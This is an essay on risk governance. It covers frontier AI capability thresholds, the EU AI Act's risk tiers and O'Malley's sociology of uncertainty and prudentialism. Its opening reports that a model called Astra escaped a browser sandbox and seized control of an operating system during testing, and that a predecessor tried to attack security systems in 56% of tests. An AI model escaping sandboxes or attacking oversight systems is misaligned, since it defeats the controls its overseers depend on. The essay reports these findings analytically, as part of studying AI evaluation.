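By 1 September OpenAI had proof of Astra's dangerousness of a kind that no psychiatrist could obtain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and released it two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

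These experiments show what Astra can do, but they don't establish how it will behave. OpenAI therefore ran tests that deliberately gave a model a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but the nineteenth-century difficulty remains, because a model that behaves well in a test may still do harm outside it.

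### Likeness and proxies

Anthropic uses different kinds of evidence for its two chemical and biological weapons thresholds. Its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which require rare expertise. Anthropic treats its model Claude Opus 5.5 as meeting CB-1 because it is about as capable as earlier models that the company had cautiously placed in that class. When discussing Mythos 5.1, a slightly older model, Anthropic had said it was hard to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold.

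For CB-2, specialists examined Opus 5.5 itself. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers after relying on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that non-experts would miss. Anthropic concluded that it could not replace scarce human experts and so fell short of CB-2. This resembles clinical judgement, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that such decisions depend on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The judgement can be close. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for an earlier model, Anthropic called its CB-2 finding much less clear than for previous models.

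Claude Haiku 5.5 is a small model for high-volume work. Because it was not among the most advanced models, Anthropic assessed its abilities in this area with automated tests alone. Anthropic treated Haiku as meeting CB-1 and reasoned that it must fall short of CB-2 because more capable models did. This is closer to predetection, since scores and comparisons determine the safeguards without an expert examining the model.

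Even these scores are not risk factors in the full sense, because nobody has observed a correlation between them and harm. The planners of GAMIN could have followed the children and checked whether the mother's age predicted harm. AI researchers have no record of catastrophes to check against, so they can check only whether one test score predicts another score or an ability.

A shared limit based on a single number would go further towards predetection. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made such a proposal on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, in *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers usually report its logarithm:

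log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of pieces of text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses this standard formula, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the later model.

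Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. These limits would apply before anyone had found a particular danger in a particular model, much as the EU's AI Act bases duties on the amount of computing used in training. He acknowledges that perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure, because developers use different test data and because a model that reasons step by step before answering becomes more capable without any fall in perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore miss some gains in ability.

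Castel's remarks about administrators apply more directly, since the developers that write these policies also decide what each category means. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic used to define CB-2 by the help a model could give to moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the revised wording, the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though on its face the new wording is a stricter test for counting a model as dangerous. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra came near the Critical level. Outside examiners can report what a model did, but they do not set the thresholds, just as the specialists under the law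 of 1975 did not decide who was handicapped.

### Products and people

The main difference from Castel's cases is that a model is a product, while the patients and mothers were people with rights. A harmless man in an asylum has lost his liberty, and a mother flagged because she is foreign can object that officials are judging her by what others have done. If a developer holds back a harmless model, it loses money and its customers have to wait. Medicines regulators already keep drugs off the market until the manufacturer has shown that they are safe, and this is widely accepted. Examiners can also copy a model, repeat a test thousands of times and remove the model's tendency to refuse, none of which they could do to a patient. Castel's worry about liberty is therefore a poor argument against testing or delaying models.

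The argument applies better to the people who use the models. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it has assessed as higher risk. It also admits that its monitoring may interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Although Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, Anthropic restricts its use for biological research that could serve good or harmful ends. A biologist with an ordinary project may therefore lose access because of what somebody else could do with the same answers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed to allow life sciences work, but to use it she would have to be admitted to a trusted-access programme, and the company would then be assessing her as well as its model.

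## Risk tiers in the EU AI Act

Frontier AI developers write their own capability thresholds, but EU legislators have decided which uses of AI count as risky. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems into risk tiers, legal classes that each carry a fixed set of duties. In July 2026 a second law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed some of the classes and postponed many of the duties. Lawyers call it the Digital Omnibus on AI, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

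The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which is close to the formula for expected loss. But the legislators seldom estimated either quantity and mostly drew up lists of uses of AI. Critics dispute whether such lists amount to risk regulation.

### How the Act sorts systems

The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains the Act with a pyramid of four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. In 2019, a German commission on data ethics had recommended a similar pyramid with five levels. The European Commission's pyramid leaves out several distinctions in the law and the separate rules for general-purpose models.

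| Class | Examples | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Social scoring; inferring emotions at work | Nobody may sell or use the system for this | 2 February 2025; two new bans on 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Article 6(2), Annex III) | Recruitment; university admissions | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 |
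| High-risk products (Article 6(1), Annex I) | Some medical devices | Largely the same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency cases (Article 50) | Chatbots; AI-generated images | Tell people about the AI; mark its output | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on sale |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk (Articles 51 and 55) | The largest language models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 2 August 2025 for new models |
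| Everything else | Spam filters | No specific duties | None |

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product must be assessed by an outside body. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

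Article 5 bans practices regardless of the technology used. It makes some exceptions. For example, the police may use live facial recognition in public places to prevent a terrorist attack. The Omnibus adds two bans that take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks these bans if it sells a system intended to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from its system and the company has not installed adequate safeguards.

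The pyramid's "limited risk" level is not really a tier. Gil Gasiola points out in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that the duties in Article 50 apply to any system that meets their conditions, including a high-risk one. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also tell them that they are talking to a machine. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty.

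### The threshold for general-purpose models

The Act has a separate track for general-purpose models, because a list of uses does not work when a developer cannot know everything customers will do with its model. It presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

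Engineers often estimate the training compute of a language model with the formula

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 18 trillion pieces it needs about 1.08 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies. Nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous between these two points.

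The legal scholar Martin Ebers, one of the critics Gil Gasiola cites, objects that a model's risk also depends on its design, the quality of its training and how people use it. Some smaller models outperform larger ones. Ebers also attributes the threshold to politics, since France and Germany lobbied to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. He adds that the Act describes systemic risk by its effects on the EU market or society as a whole, without mentioning probability.

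These are good reasons not to read 10²⁵ as a measure of risk. The threshold is still useful as a trigger for closer examination, because a developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. The Commission can change the threshold, add other indicators, or designate models on other grounds.

### A CV-screening tool

If a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for an employer, the company is the *provider* and the employer is the *deployer*. Gil Gasiola proposes classifying such a tool with a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions, instead of the pyramid of risk tiers.

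The provider first checks whether the software is an AI system. It is, because it infers from a CV how to produce a recommendation. Ranking CVs is not a prohibited practice, and the software is not part of a regulated product such as a medical device. But recruitment is one of the uses in Annex III, so the software is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Although legislators have classed the general use as high-risk, the provider may assess whether its own system is exempt. A provider could plausibly claim the exemption for software that only removes duplicate job applications. A tool that ranks applicants by their predicted performance at work does not qualify, because such prediction is profiling and the Act withholds the exemption from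 any system that profiles people.

The provider of the duplicate-remover must document its assessment before selling the software, and must register the software in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties. Providers of minimal-risk systems have neither duty, so Gil Gasiola adds a "non-high-risk" level between high and minimal.

His diagram also covers exceptions to the bans, which the Act leaves unclear. An employer may use AI to infer emotions for medical or safety reasons. Gil Gasiola thinks such a system is still excessively risky and the law allows it only because its benefits outweigh the risk, so he would put it directly into the high-risk class. Predicting crime is different, because the ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. A system that uses other evidence falls outside the ban, so its provider should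 go on to the remaining questions. Gil Gasiola's interpretation is sensible, but the Act does not spell it out.

The provider of the ranking tool must set up a risk management system under Article 9 and maintain it for as long as the software is in use. The provider must identify and estimate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures against them. It must consider the intended use and also foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs.

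Here the provider can measure real frequencies. Suppose it tests the software on 10,000 men and 10,000 women with equivalent qualifications, and the software shortlists 1,000 of the men and 800 of the women. The rates are 10% for men and 8% for women, a gap far too large to put down to chance. The severity of the harm is harder to estimate. The French law of 1898 relied on scales of compensation for injuries, but no such scale exists for a missed interview. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level but does not set a number for that level.

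The provider must then carry out a conformity assessment to check the software against the Act's requirements. The European Union's Omnibus notes that, of the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones can need an assessment by an outside body. Our provider does its own assessment using the procedure in Annex VI, titled "Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control" in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act.

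According to Fry (2025) in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, the provider's remaining steps before selling the software are to register it and sign a declaration of conformity. The provider must then monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents, and a substantial change requires a new assessment.

### Evidence for the list

Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act are not risk-based. His most damaging evidence concerns how the list of high-risk uses was drawn up. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations, some of which used closed questions with suggested answers, and admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Parliament and the Council then added more uses with little or no explanation. Grozdanovski and De Cooman also concluded that regulators were "generally disinterested in statistical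 evidence" about the harmful features of AI systems.

Nineteenth-century insurers could consult accident figures from the mines, but EU legislators had no comparable data when they drafted Annex III. They could not have shown that recruitment software causes more expected harm than, say, a search engine. The tiers reflect what politicians worried about most, which may not match the expected harm.

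Ebers also finds the classes both too wide and too narrow. The tool that removes duplicates falls under Annex III until its provider makes the case for an exemption, while autonomous weapons fall outside the Act. He would prefer more case-by-case assessment and a general weighing of benefits against risks. EU law on medical devices already lets a manufacturer accept a risk if the benefits outweigh it. A hospital might reasonably choose an opaque diagnostic model over a transparent one that misses more tumours, but it is unclear whether the AI Act allows this trade-off.

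The lack of evidence is a serious objection to calling the tiers a ranking of risks, but a weaker objection to having a list. A list may cover some low-risk systems, just as a speed limit binds careful drivers, but providers can read Annex III before they write any code. Case-by-case assessment would require someone to estimate each system's risk from the same scarce data. The reasons for a list still need to be recorded so that people can correct it later. Article 7 sets criteria for the Commission to use when it changes Annex III, including a system's likely benefits, but Ebers notes that no official document explains how legislators applied such criteria to the original entries.

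He also objects that risk regulation can neglect individual rights. If the software rejects a woman because of her sex, it has discriminated against her, however rarely this happens to others. Risk regulation is based on totals, so it may allow her loss as part of a tolerable average. Bernoulli's calculation about inoculation had the same difficulty. Still, discrimination rates can help an inspector with a small staff decide which provider to visit first, as long as nobody treats a low rate as permission to discriminate.

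### Whose harms are on the list?

Fry claims that calculating risk reproduces existing inequalities. Somebody has to decide which outcomes are undesirable and how much they matter, and people in power are likely to overlook harms they have never experienced. Fry's example is searches for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned a disproportionate number of pictures of black women. Such results may affect careers, but image search is not among the uses in Annex III.

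Fry also criticizes the Act for not explaining how the risks were calculated, which conflicts with part of this argument. If nobody calculated them, the inequality must come from the choice of what to put on the list, and more calculation might even reduce it. The CV tool's gap between 8% and 10%, for example, can be seen only by comparing rates, not in any single rejection. A company needs sensitive data to compare rates by ethnic origin. The Omnibus allows more companies, including employers and providers of systems outside the high-risk class, to use these data to detect bias if strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

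The list does not ignore disadvantaged groups either, since discrimination is an obvious reason to include recruitment and access to public services. Fry's claim is most convincing for harms outside Annex III, which the Act does not require any provider to look for. Gil Gasiola finds the same gap from a lawyer's point of view. The Act has no mechanism for moving a minimal-risk system to a higher class if it turns out to pose significant risks in practice.

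### Are the tiers a form of governmentality?

In *Risky Applications*, Galan and Schmidt examine the Commission's 2021 draft using Foucault's genealogical method, which traces how a notion acquired its present meaning and effects. They treat risk in the draft as a form of knowledge, a style of thought and a technique for monitoring and calculating. The argument for calling the tiers governmentality is that they make a field visible, attach duties to classes, and create providers who must document themselves.

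Once the high-risk rules apply, officials should be able to use an EU database to look up the CV-screening tools on sale in the EU, along with any recruitment software whose provider has claimed an exemption. Most AI systems will never appear in it because they are minimal-risk. The database will list tools but, unlike a mortality table, will not show how often they harm people. Reports of serious incidents may eventually provide some rates, but applicants who are not shortlisted can seldom tell why, so they will have little to report.

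The fact that the Act attaches duties to classes does little to show that its tiers govern through risk, since the rules on driving licences do the same. The tiers are also not risk in Ewald's sense, because the Act neither pools losses nor compensates anyone. They are closer to Castel's risk factors, because duties attach to a tool on the basis of a listed characteristic, before it has done any harm.

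The premise about the provider has the most support. A company that sells CV software must classify its product, estimate the risks, keep the records, assess itself and sign the declaration. Even a company that claims an exemption must document its reasons. The law works mainly through the company's own staff, and an official may never visit.

All this requires lawyers, test data and orderly files, which many small firms do not have. The Act originally allowed only microenterprises to use a simpler form of quality management (the internal procedures meant to keep a product compliant). The Omnibus extends this option to all small and medium-sized companies, which, according to its preamble, make up most of the companies in the Union.

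### The Act as product-safety law

Most of this can be described in legal terms, without Foucault. Since 2008 the EU has regulated many products under its New Legislative Framework. The manufacturer of a machine looks for hazards, follows technical standards, keeps a file and declares that the machine conforms to the law. Outside bodies assess some of the more dangerous products before they reach the market, and authorities check products already on it. The high-risk rules apply this model to software. Galan and Schmidt themselves find continuity between the draft Act and product-safety law.

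This reading explains well why providers document their own systems, since manufacturers were keeping such files long before the AI Act. It also explains, more specifically than governmentality studies do, why the EU treats discrimination in hiring much like a faulty machine. Ebers explains that the EU has no general power to harmonise national laws to protect human rights, but it can remove barriers to trade in its internal market. Legislators therefore had to protect rights through a law about products.

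The two readings are compatible, because Foucault counted law among the tactics of government and product-safety law already shaped how manufacturers behave. The governmentality reading also raises the question of what kind of company the rules assume, which matters in practice, as the exceptions for small firms show.

The Act also protects rights directly, most clearly through its bans. It prohibits social scoring, for example, however low the measured rate of harm. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended text, lists two rights for individuals: to complain to a market surveillance authority, and to obtain an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. A rejected applicant may therefore learn what part the software played, but to get compensation she has to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. Injured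 workers in 1898, by contrast, received compensation without a judgment of fault.

### Programme and practice

Scholars of governmentality write more about programmes than about practice, a habit that Pat O'Malley, Lorna Weir and Clifford Shearing criticised in 1997. The AI Act shows why this can mislead. A scholar who relied on the 2024 text would describe providers of CV software as managing risks and assessing their own compliance, but the Omnibus delayed these requirements by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the requirements for high-risk products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

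The European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Private organisations write many of these standards, and Galan and Schmidt had argued that the technical details these organisations settle would be crucial to the regulation of risk. The delay supports their argument, because Article 9 requires a provider to manage risk but a standard has to specify which tests to run.

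Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that software for convenience or better performance does not count as one merely because it is inside a regulated product. They moved machinery largely out of the Act and into its own law. They also weakened a duty already in force. Since February 2025 companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently well, but now they need only take measures to support such understanding. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is therefore too generous when it claims that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The new bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material make the Act stricter, and respond to "nudification" apps that had spread since 2024.

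Some of the Act is already enforceable. Authorities can act against prohibited practices, and the transparency duties have applied since August 2026, when the Commission, through its AI Office, also gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. According to Eduverse, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. But if an authority catches one offender in a hundred, a fine of €15 million has an expected cost of €150,000, which may be less than a large company would spend on compliance. The deterrent effect therefore depends on how many inspectors the authorities have and what they look for.

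A provider of CV software can also avoid the high-risk duties for longer by launching early. If it lawfully sells the first copy before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling that model to private employers after that date without meeting these duties, until it significantly changes the design. It must then meet all of them, including the conformity assessment. At least under this Act, a provider that discovers its software puts women at a disadvantage therefore has a reason to leave the design alone.

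## Uncertainty and the prudent subject

A provider of CV software may have no figures on how employers misuse such tools, so someone has to imagine what a hurried recruiter would do with a ranked list and judge how likely that is. Pat O'Malley uses the term "uncertainty" for this way of dealing with the future, in which people rely on estimate, experience or foresight instead of statistical frequencies. Authorities used it before they had statistics, and they still do.

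O'Malley's *Uncertain subjects* (2000) argues that scholars of governmentality had largely overlooked uncertainty. Ewald had written about accident tables and Castel about risk factors, which might suggest that modern authorities govern the future mainly through statistics. In his book *Risk, Uncertainty and Government*, O'Malley treats risk and uncertainty as complementary techniques, not natural states of things. Both belong to liberal government, which works through people's own decisions.

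A city council can count falls on icy pavements and send its gritting lorries to the streets with the most. A court can also hold a shopkeeper liable because she should have foreseen that somebody would slip on her steps. The authorities can use both techniques in the same winter. O'Malley asks how they act on the chance of a fall, whereas Knight would have asked whether anyone could calculate it.

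### Reasonable foresight

In *Uncertain Governance and Resilient Subjects in the Risk Society*, O'Malley (2013) describes Jeremy Bentham's "disposition to look forward" as the liberal duty of foresight. This duty requires people to imagine what an action might lead to and use everyday experience to estimate the likely results. Nineteenth-century liberals expected this of everyone, and judges made it a standard in the law of contract and negligence.

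The leading English case on contract is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A broken crankshaft had stopped a mill in Gloucester, and a carrier was late in delivering the shaft to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The millers sued for the profits they lost during the delay. The court ruled that someone who breaks a contract is liable only for losses that arise naturally from the breach, or that both parties could reasonably have had in mind when they made the contract. A carrier would not normally expect a mill to stand idle for lack of one shaft, so the jury should not have counted the lost profits. The rule gives later millers a reason to tell the carrier if they have no spare, and the carrier can then charge more or refuse the job.

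In negligence, a court asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the harm and taken care to avoid it. Ewald described a judge who works backwards from the damage to somebody's fault. O'Malley draws attention to the rule's effect on everyone else, since a shopkeeper who knows it will put down salt before anybody falls.

An actuary's table would have been little help to the judges in *Hadley*, because a table covers many similar events and they had to consider a single shaft. A judge can even consider a machine invented last month, but has to decide what a reasonable person would have thought, and another judge may disagree. An actuary who estimates 100 accidents will learn within a year whether the estimate was accurate, but a finding that a harm was foreseeable is never tested this way.

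The two techniques often mix. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman in the road. Players had hit balls into that road about six times in thirty years, so the club could have foreseen another. The House of Lords still decided that the club was not negligent, because the chance of hitting anyone was so small. The judges used a frequency, but they did not say what number would have been too high. Insurers also mix the techniques. O'Malley reports that fire insurance was profitable and fairly stable well into the twentieth century without actuarial tables.

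For O'Malley, uncertainty matters most when people want the future to differ from the past. Knight's manufacturer, for instance, may hope to profit by doing something competitors have not. *Uncertain subjects* argues that enterprise therefore fits badly with statistical risk, and that uncertainty will remain central to liberal societies however many risk techniques they adopt.

### Thrift, life insurance and prudentialism

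Scholars of governmentality use "subject" for the kind of person that a way of governing presupposes and tries to produce. O'Malley finds two main subjects of foresight in Bentham: the thrifty worker, who denies himself small pleasures and saves for hard times, and the entrepreneur. In the nineteenth century, venturing into the unknown was mostly for wealthy white men. Nobody expected a labourer to try it, because the community might have to support him if he failed or was injured.

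O'Malley (2004) writes in *The Uncertain Promise of Risk* that promoters of insurance had presented it since the late eighteenth century as security for the middle classes and a lesson in thrift for the poor. A labourer who paid a few pence a week towards his own funeral was both providing for his family and practising self-denial. By 1900 comparatively few households in western Europe were uninsured. According to Legal History Blog's *O'Malley on Imagining Insurance* (2010), O'Malley's chapter on British life insurance connects such changes with changes in liberalism.

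Social insurance, which Ewald saw as a form of solidarity, kept part of this older morality. Workers had to contribute, and in the first half of the twentieth century supporters of social insurance thought that contributing preserved workers' independence and dignity. A sick worker could claim a benefit he had paid for instead of having to ask for charity.

O'Malley (1992), in *Risk, power and crime prevention*, described a later change to a form of government he called prudentialism, in which individuals and organisations are expected to foresee and manage their own risks. Under social insurance, a bricklayer with a bad back draws on a fund that his whole trade or nation has to join, whereas under prudentialism he is expected to have bought his own policy, kept some savings and learned to lift properly.

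Prudentialism resembles Victorian thrift, but there are now far more statistics about the risks the bricklayer faces. His insurer may price his policy by age and occupation, and his doctor can tell him which habits are linked to back trouble. He still has to decide how much cover to buy without knowing whether he will need it. He therefore uses foresight to choose among products that other people have designed using statistical tables.

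O'Malley connects the change with neo-liberal governments, which since the 1970s have favoured markets and competition over collective provision. They kept most contributory social insurance but promoted private protection alongside it, ideally to replace it eventually. Baker and Simon (2001), in *Embracing Risk*, describe a similar shift. For much of the twentieth century, industrial countries dealt with social problems by spreading risk, and more recently they have also used risk to encourage individuals to claim less from collective funds.

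In the 1992 paper, O'Malley also argued that the place of risk techniques depends on the political programmes they serve. He was answering scholars who thought these techniques were replacing discipline because they were more efficient. Conservative governments had curtailed some risk-based programmes and expanded punishment, which would be odd if efficiency decided which techniques governments used.

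### Burglary and responsibilization

The British government's 1964 policy paper *The War Against Crime* assumed that good policing, research and the treatment of offenders would bring crime down. From the mid-1980s, official documents commonly warned that government agencies could not control crime alone. David Garland (1996), in *The Limits of the Sovereign State*, called the resulting policy a "responsibilization strategy". Responsibilization is the transfer of responsibility for some form of protection from the state to private people or organizations, who then answer for it. Garland drew on O'Malley's account of how police policies shifted crime prevention to individuals and the market.

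Burglary was first a matter for the police, who recorded about 295,000 burglaries of homes in England and Wales in 1980. The police cleared up only 29% of them (Winchester and Jackson, *Residential Burglary*, 1982), leaving about 209,000 unsolved. More detectives might have raised the clear-up rate, but officials had a reason to look for other methods. As a criminologist quoted by Garland pointed out, potential offenders are numerous and hard to recognise, while we at least know what property we want to protect and where it is.

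The government then turned to householders, using advertisements and leaflets to promote crime prevention and supporting Neighbourhood Watch, in which residents look out for one another's homes. Garland notes that such campaigns tried to create a sense of duty as well as give advice. They were also based on a different idea of the burglar, as an opportunist who will climb through an open window but may pass a locked one.

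A household insurer can make the same advice expensive to ignore. Suppose burglars enter 4% of homes in a district each year and the average claim is £1,500, so the expected loss per home is £60 a year. If good locks halve the chance of a burglary, the insurer can take £30 off the annual premium, and a householder who spends £120 on locks will recover the money in four years. The insurer may also make using them a condition of cover. A customer who leaves a window open could then lose £1,500 despite having paid her premium. The insurer bases the discount on how often burglaries happen, but the condition requires the customer to show foresight every time she leaves the house.

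Precautions that protect one household do not always protect others. The British Home Office studied car theft after manufacturers began fitting steering locks to all new cars in 1971, and asked whether physical barriers reduce crime or just displace it. If a lock sends a burglar next door, it protects its owner without reducing crime on the street. The neighbour then has a stronger reason to buy a lock, so private prudence can spread even when it prevents little crime overall.

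In *Reinventing Prevention*, O'Malley and Hutchinson (2007) ask why crime prevention developed so late, given that risk-based fire prevention was largely in place by about 1900. Insurers had helped to promote fire prevention because they shared an interest in protecting property. O'Malley and Hutchinson conclude that crime prevention is a poor example of a general move to a "risk society", and they give more weight to neo-liberal government and the insurance industry.

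### The same figures, different politics

O'Malley, in *Governmentality and the analysis of risk*, holds that very little follows directly from the statistics in a risk technique. Genetic risk factors in pregnancy, profiles of suspected terrorists and speed limits on roads have little in common beyond the use of probabilities. In each case, someone has decided what the problem is, whose behaviour should change and what a good result would be, and these decisions determine most of the technique's effects on people.

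Burglary statistics can be used for solidarity or for exclusion. Suppose burglars broke into 100 of a district's 1,000 homes last year, and those homes have a 12% chance of being burgled this year, compared with 3% for the other 900. At £1,500 a burglary, the expected loss is £180 for a recent victim and £45 for everyone else. An insurer that charges each household its own expected loss will make recent victims pay four times as much, and may refuse to cover them at all. If all 1,000 households pay the same premium, it is £58.50, of which the other 900 each contribute £13.50 towards the victims' cover.

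A council might use the same figures to decide where to fit free locks. It can expect 39 burglaries, 12 of them in the 100 homes, so fitting locks in a tenth of the houses would address nearly a third of the expected burglaries. Forrester, Chatterton and Pease (1988) describe a British project of this kind. The local housing department, the gas and electricity companies and other bodies gave priority to people whom burglars had targeted more than once. They improved the security of these homes, removed coin-operated fuel meters, which burglars often raided, and organised small groups of neighbours. A preliminary evaluation found a substantial fall in burglary and no sign that it had shifted to nearby areas.

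O'Malley is right that an insurer and a council can draw opposite conclusions from the same table, but he understates how much better data can change what insurers do. An insurer that cannot tell recent victims from other customers has to charge them all the same. Better data let it exclude the victims, and competition may then make exclusion hard to avoid, since a rival can offer the other 900 customers a premium of £45 and leave the first insurer with the victims. To keep the flat premium, a government would have to make the pool compulsory or pay the difference itself. This supports O'Malley's view that institutions decide the politics of risk, but it also means new statistics can disrupt an arrangement nobody has voted to change.

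### Resilience

O'Malley's 2013 article examines attempts to govern events that past frequencies do little to predict. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the official American commission of inquiry named a lack of imagination as the most important failure and wanted to find a way of "bureaucratizing" imagination. O'Malley thinks this would be difficult because bureaucracies follow rules and officials can imagine far more attacks than they can prepare for. When the commission judged that imagination had been lacking, it already knew which of the many imagined attacks had taken place.

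Some officials responded with preparedness, which means planning for the consequences of a disaster that they may fail to prevent. They act out attacks using maps and computer models, and ask experts to estimate when and how one might come. Others changed how they used statistics. O'Malley takes an example from the geographer Louise Amoore, in which a passenger who pays cash, chooses a certain meal and flies on a certain route is flagged for further investigation. Nobody has to explain why these facts go together, and officials may drop the rule once it stops being useful. O'Malley regards such methods as a hybrid of statistics and speculation.

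Resilience is the capacity to adapt to whatever happens, so people can be trained in it without knowing which disasters they will face. O'Malley's main example is the American army, which required all 1.1 million of its troops to train in emotional resilience. One programme, at Fort Bragg, had modules on optimism, spirituality, social support and redefining a crisis as a challenge. Business manuals in the 2000s gave similar advice.

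The thrifty worker saved so that a bad year would not ruin him, whereas a resilient person is meant to come out of the bad year stronger. O'Malley connects this hope with the neo-liberal picture of everyone as an entrepreneur of their own life. Bentham's second subject has become a model for private soldiers and office workers, although they may have much less money to fall back on than a Victorian capitalist did.

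The evidence for the training was weak given its aims. The module on coping drew on research in which Gulf War veterans with the relevant skills had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress. But veterans with milder symptoms may have found it easier to cope actively, so the correlation does not show that teaching the skills would protect soldiers, let alone help them thrive.

### Did the state retreat?

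Garland thinks that responsibilization, where it succeeds, leaves the central state more powerful than before. He rejects the idea, which prudentialism can suggest, that the state withdraws and leaves people to look after themselves. British criminal justice agencies grew during the period he describes, and most developed countries were sending many more people to prison. Governments also took on new work organising partnerships, funding local projects and persuading companies to cooperate.

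The police were also blaming householders long before neo-liberalism. The Conversation's *Can the Victorians teach us how to treat careless victims of crime* quotes Manchester's police authority, which in 1833 condemned people's "very great carelessness" in securing their premises at night. In 1860 a Liverpool magistrate suggested that shopkeepers who displayed goods outside should not recover the cost of prosecuting thieves, because he thought the displays unfairly tempted the poor. Garland reports a similar proposal from 1980 to charge retailers for prosecutions, but its aim was to make them do more about shoplifting.

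These facts are strong evidence against a simple story of retreat, but weaker evidence against O'Malley's account, because he wrote in 1992 that punishment was expanding and later that neo-liberal governments had kept most contributory social insurance. The sociologist Nikolas Rose (2000) is more cautious, describing changes in crime control as at most hesitant, incomplete and contested. The case that prudentialism was a programme is good, but showing how far it replaced collective protection would require separate evidence about spending and services.

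### People who refuse the role

Phil Kay, an assistant chief constable in Leicestershire, once questioned whether the police should investigate burglaries of students who had left their doors and windows unlocked. The *Daily Mail* accused the police of blaming victims, and local politicians replied that "burglary is burglary", rejecting the idea that careless householders lose their claim to the state's help.

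Criminologists had anticipated such resistance. Garland cites a 1980 paper by Engstad and Evans, who thought a group was very unlikely to accept responsibility immediately for crime on its property, and who blamed the failure of many schemes on the lack of any means to make members do their part. He adds that politicians supported Neighbourhood Watch much more than its success in preventing crime justified. This is a serious problem for an approach that concentrates on programmes. An army can order soldiers to attend a course on resilience, but a researcher who studies the order learns little about whether the soldiers come to see danger as an opportunity.

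Many people did buy the locks. *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis* (Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues, 2017) used crime surveys from England and Wales for 1992 to 2011/12. It found that effective combinations of door locks, window locks and security lighting spread rapidly while burglary fell steeply, and concluded that better security had probably helped cause the fall. But buying a lock is weak evidence that the buyer has accepted the whole role of the prudent subject. She may want the insurer's discount, or be afraid of burglars, and still expect the police to come if someone forces the door.

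## Responsibility placed on AI developers

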